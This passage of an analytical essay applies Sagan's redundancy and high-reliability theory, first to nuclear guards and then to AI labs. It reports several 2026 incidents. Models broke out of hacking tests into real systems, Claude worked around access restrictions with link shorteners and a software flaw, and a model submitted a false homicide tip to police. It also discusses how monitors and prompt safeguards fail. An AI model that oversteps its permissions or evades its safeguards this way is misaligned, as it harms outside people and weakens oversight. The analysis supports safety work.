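Dulac and colleagues would replace the Berkeley organizations' stories and simulations with formal hazard analysis, in which engineers work systematically through the ways a design could cause harm. This should find more failures than storytelling, but someone still has to specify the system correctly, which the lander's engineers had not done. *Machine Failing* (2024) raises a related complaint about the military, which often has contractors write its software with little input from its users. Both older theories neglect this stage, so their accounts of accidents begin too late.

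### Three ways redundancy can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear sites. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might make the sites less secure. He described three ways this could happen, and Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his description at length.

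Sagan's concern about common-mode failure was that an extra part can itself bring down all the others. Another engine can keep an airliner flying when the rest stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Boeing weighed that benefit against that risk for the 777 and chose two engines. Similarly, the more guards a site hires, the more likely it is that one of them is an insider working for the attackers. The bomber over Thule was a backup that posed the same kind of risk, because its own crash could have looked like an attack.

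An illustrative calculation shows why there can be a best number of safeguards. Suppose each one fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and each one also brings a 0.005 chance of causing the accident itself. With *n* safeguards, the total risk is approximately

0.1ⁿ + 0.005 × *n*.

| Safeguards | Chance that all of them fail | Chance that one causes the accident | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
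| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | about 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The fourth safeguard increases the overall risk because it removes less than a tenth of a percentage point and adds half a point. If each safeguard had only a 0.05% chance of causing the accident, adding a fourth would reduce the risk, but adding a fifth would increase it. The right number of safeguards therefore depends on a small probability that an organization can rarely measure, which is why Sagan thought it so hard to know when to stop adding them.

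His second mechanism, social shirking, applies to people. A guard who knows that there are other guards may pay less attention because of it. Engineers leave this out when they apply redundancy calculations designed for machines to a workforce.

Overcompensation happens when people take more risks because they feel safer. Sagan cites research finding that childproof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents stopped putting the bottles away. He explains the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 in the same way. Engineers feared that cold weather would stiffen an O-ring in the booster rocket. Four senior managers at Morton Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, had supported a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second O-ring behind the first. The cold affected both O-rings. Sagan prefers this explanation to the common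 one that NASA was under pressure to launch. The managers' testimony shows that the backup reassured them, though people under pressure may be easier to reassure.

The nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn replied in the same issue of *Risk Analysis* with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004). He agreed that guards are not like spare parts and added other dangers, such as tired guards on long shifts and hurried background checks. But he argued that Sagan had shown only a need for careful design, and that extra guards might still bring a large benefit.

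How much extra guards help depends on how one models shirking. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. The force is most effective with two guards, at about 84 percent, and is useless with six. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level. The force then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly. If the reduction is only 5 percent, the force's effectiveness climbs to nearly 100 percent and stays there for any plausible number of guards. No public data showed which curve was right.

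More guards can also make each one more effective. Some guards at US nuclear plants had said that they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose, and a larger force might give them a reason to stay. A traitor who could be disastrous in a force of five might hardly matter in a force of twenty. A larger force can also ensure that nobody works alone at a critical post. Bunn wanted regulators to collect evidence from mock attacks, in which both sides use weapons like those in laser tag. He recognized that this evidence would be limited because guards know when the test is coming and are less likely to shirk.

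Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer and found support for two of them. The simulation in the conference version started with eight guards at sites that needed ten. Managers hired more, but they could properly supervise only ten, so the risk of infiltration grew with the force. Security improved for a while, then fell before it reached the target. Social shirking did not cause a decline by itself, but it wasted guards and made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation did not backfire by itself either, but managers who felt secure opened more risky facilities, which left little margin when infiltration began.

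The simulation shows what follows from Sagan's assumptions but contains no data on how real guards behave. Its result for shirking depends on the same choice Bunn had questioned, because Ghaffarzadegan assumed a guard's effectiveness levels off at 55 percent, however many others there are. As a remedy, he tested expanding supervision along with the guard force, which kept security much closer to its target than hiring alone.

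## Judging AI labs by the four factors (2018 to 2026)

High reliability theory entered AI research mostly as general advice. Dietterich argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that when an organization uses AI for high-risk work, its people and its AI system together must function as a high reliability organization. Critch and Krueger suggested in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that the research might someday yield quantitative principles for delegating work to powerful AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended high reliability practices in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) but thought AI labs would have to go further. A more capable model often scores better on some safety measures too, so a lab can mistake ordinary progress for reduced risk.

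*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) contains the list closest to Sagan's. The list includes a priority on safety, redundancy, decentralized decisions, training, a strong culture and limited trial and error. The paper credits it to Weick and covers AI systems in use, not the companies that build them. Nobody appears to have judged AI labs on Sagan's four factors one by one, so the judgments below extend his framework to cases he did not study. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which published several reports on its own failures in 2026. A company that reports its mistakes can look worse than one that does not, and the same problem affects Sagan's evidence on near misses.

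### Break-ins during safety tests

Labs test a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. They switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking, which makes it especially important to keep the model inside the test. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test by combining several exploits, then compromised another organization's live systems. This became known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models.

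OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records, and on 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes them to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test connected to the internet. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. The same partner had built all four tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

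The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

That is about one run in five, while Anthropic's first three cases came from roughly 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The rates are hard to compare because Anthropic counted every transcript in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did. The institute's runs had internet access and all used one challenge. Neither rate is an estimate of how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use with its safeguards on.

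### Leadership

High reliability theorists expect leaders to make safety a priority and pay for it, and Sagan asked how far down the ranks that priority reaches. Published principles are weak evidence on either point. Anthropic tells Claude, in the constitution it released in January 2026, that Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. Both documents mainly govern how models behave, so a manager deciding whether to delay a launch could follow either one and still put the launch date ahead of safety.

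Anthropic's filing to go public is more relevant because it determines who can overrule the company's leaders. According to an October 2026 Fortune article on the filing, a trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The co-founders control 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders would therefore find it hard to make the company cut corners on safety. But safety depends heavily on what a few people want, and the company still has to compete for customers.

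The best evidence that leaders put safety first is what they gave up for it. In April 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For about a month, it also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which a model practices and earns rewards. A badly designed environment can teach a model to cheat. During the freeze Anthropic flagged over 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

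However, the company needed the freeze because it had been producing environments faster than it could check them. The wider security effort also overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the break-ins reported in July happened.

Competition limits what one company's leaders can do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a verifiable way to pace development together. Its leaders seem willing to make sacrifices for safety when they can see a problem, but Sagan's Malmstrom case is a reason to ask what they would do if a rival were about to overtake them. Holding back a finished model while a competitor sold a similar one would be strong evidence in their favor, while launching over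 a documented safety objection would count heavily against them.

### Redundancy

Anthropic admitted that before the July incidents it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense," the configuration of the test environment. It has since added several more. Someone must verify that the environment is sealed, the prompt must state what is off limits, and a monitoring program can block an action before it runs, end the test and alert a person. Partners should also check that each challenge is solvable, because a model that cannot complete a task often tries another way.

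These layers are only partly independent. In the July cases, Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, so when it did have access, it had some reason to treat real computers as part of the simulation. One false belief about the environment both disabled the network barrier and made the prompt misleading, which is a common-mode failure. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access."

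The prompt was only part of the problem. Anthropic reported that when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked them, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of harm.

Monitoring also has shared weaknesses. Anthropic's first search for break-ins relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts, which staff found while collecting records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. A reviewer built from the same kind of model may overlook the same things. Monitors also often read a model's written reasoning, and Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on that reasoning in some runs, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing. In December 2026, the UK AI Security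 Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are getting harder to oversee.

Outside audits could help if the auditors do not depend on the lab for their information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most auditors currently use only public information and products. Where labs grant more access, they can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the first. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth.

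A lab could measure how independent its monitors are by planting faults. Suppose it plants 100, and two monitors each miss ten. If the misses are independent, about one fault should get past both. If eight get past both, the second monitor adds very little. The published results would be far more informative than a count of safeguards.

### Decentralized authority, culture and training

A lab loses little by stopping a test run, so it can safely let any employee, or even software, do so, much as a carrier lets a junior sailor abort a landing. But the company may lose a great deal by stopping a product launch, and there is little public evidence about who below the top executives can stop one.

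Some of the evidence is discouraging. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) point to safety researchers who left frontier labs and publicly complained that products had taken priority. These accounts deserve weight, but employees who were satisfied with how a lab handled their concerns had less reason to speak publicly. Barkett and colleagues want labs to answer safety objections in writing and pass them to someone outside the management chain that wants to ship. They also want a safety team that can halt a launch and that those managers cannot overrule.

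In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recommend senior safety posts and rewards for "curmudgeons," people who are relentlessly critical. They warn about constantly rushed work and about staff who follow safety procedures as ends in themselves.

Anthropic found a problem with local judgment in its own training reviews. Automated monitors flagged flawed environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag, which may be sensible but takes discretion away from the people nearest the problem. At Volk Field, a commander close to the problem had been right to doubt the alarm. Perrow described this conflict between central and local control.

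Labs hold technical drills. Before a hacking test, Anthropic's partners are supposed to have the model try to escape under close supervision, with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. The labs have published much less about whether executives rehearse withdrawing a model that customers rely on. This factor would be easier to judge if there were records of such exercises, or of an employee who delayed a launch and kept their standing in the company.

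### Learning: the false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it invented example tasks for random webpages and then performed them. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled out the form, writing that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer.

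Anthropic's instructions told the model not to log in, open accounts, buy things, give personal details or send anything destructive. But they left it free to fill out and send other forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains.

The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Police learned about it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That was 81 days after the test. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable." Press accounts put the delay at two months.

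On 9 October, Anthropic described this and other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including a government site where it should have stopped before submitting. It had worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits on its tool for fetching webpages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies.

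Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House but did not name the organizations publicly, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. It attributed most of them to "persistence," meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. The company said it was changing its training. It also suspended live internet access in all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these."

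The police tip does not fit persistence very well, because no restriction stood in the model's way. Whoever wrote the instructions had listed several harmful actions but had not thought of this one. Trial and error can add it to the list, but the next unlisted action will have the same problem.

Anthropic's response supports high reliability theory in some ways. Unlike NORAD before 1980, it had detailed records to search, and it widened the search after finding the first one incomplete. It also learned by simulation. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments vulnerable to cheating, then put it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This is good evidence that flawed training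 can produce such behavior, although Anthropic still treats the role of flawed training in the real incidents as a hypothesis.

Some evidence also supports Sagan. The repairs in August concentrated on hacking tests and training, while the October report covered failures in other evaluations and in internal use. The police tip shows that detection was slow, but not that the repairs failed, since it came before them. Anthropic accepted blame for relying on too few defenses, but also wrote that its internal security had not contributed to the July incidents because they happened in a partner's environment.

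Labs could publish the time between each incident and its discovery. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in. If that delay keeps shrinking and old kinds of failure stop recurring, the case that labs learn from incidents will be much stronger.

### Are labs getting used to warning signs?

An organization may also learn the wrong lesson from its experience. In her study of the *Challenger* disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for coming to accept warning signs as routine because earlier ones had not led to disaster. NASA engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's O-rings on earlier flights, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve.

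In their September 2026 paper, Barkett and colleagues argue that AI labs face the same danger. They cite Sagan on political pressure and bureaucratic interests but do not use his four factors. They compare the labs with NASA, Three Mile Island and Boeing's 737 MAX, and identify four causes of drift: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, structures that keep information from decision-makers, and the weakening of independent oversight. False confidence could grow, for example, if a lab releases a model that passed its tests, sees no disaster, and concludes that both the model and the tests were good.

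Their proposed test uses the revision histories of the labs' safety policies. Researchers would record whether each change made a policy stricter or looser, then compare its timing with safety findings and competitors' moves. If labs are learning, revisions should follow new safety information. If they are drifting, policies should loosen after competitive events, and clauses that allow adjustments for competition should become more entrenched.

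Nobody has yet reported results from this test, and any results may be hard to interpret. A rival's release can bring new safety information and commercial pressure in the same week. A looser rule may also be justified if better evidence shows that a risk was smaller than the lab had thought. The test would work best on revisions for which the lab has published its evidence and reasons.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is consistent with both drift and honest learning. The full record of normalization exists only after a disaster, and their examples come from physical engineering, where investigators can measure damage more easily than in an AI model. They also grant that people in AI safety are more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, and that they partly conflate companies and states. Because they chose three organizations that had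 disasters, their cases cannot show how often similar organizations recover before a disaster.

### How AI labs differ from nuclear command

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

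AI labs compete commercially, which gives them a reason to hurry. Strategic Air Command had a military adversary but no commercial competitors. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner, an industry-wide form of Sagan's overcompensation. But having several labs can also help, as when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents of its own.

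Labs also know less about their technology than the organizations in the Berkeley studies knew about theirs. A month after disclosing the July break-ins, Anthropic still could not say to what extent its models had realized the systems were real. Staff cannot train properly for failures they do not understand. But a lab can usually stop and investigate. Anthropic paused some evaluations and training for weeks, while nuclear command had to be ready to retaliate at any moment. AI tests are therefore more loosely coupled than nuclear alerts, although the difference shrinks when agents act quickly on live systems.

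The public learned about the Vandenberg warheads decades later, but about many of the AI incidents within weeks or months. Faster disclosure lets outsiders check a lab's explanation while there is still time to change its practices. However, the companies still choose much of what to publish. Awareness alone is also not a safeguard, and it wasn't one at Malmstrom, where the officers knew what a nuclear war would mean.

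The greatest difference is that an AI agent, unlike a warhead, can look for a way around its safeguards. Calculations of redundancy usually treat failures as chance events, but a persistent model may try one route after another until it finds a gap. Hacking tests reward this persistence. The model's ability to act can also help, as when Claude tried to stop the task in some of the summer's break-ins. Researchers can also rerun a model from the same point with one detail changed to see whether it behaves differently, which Sagan could not do with the commander at Volk Field.
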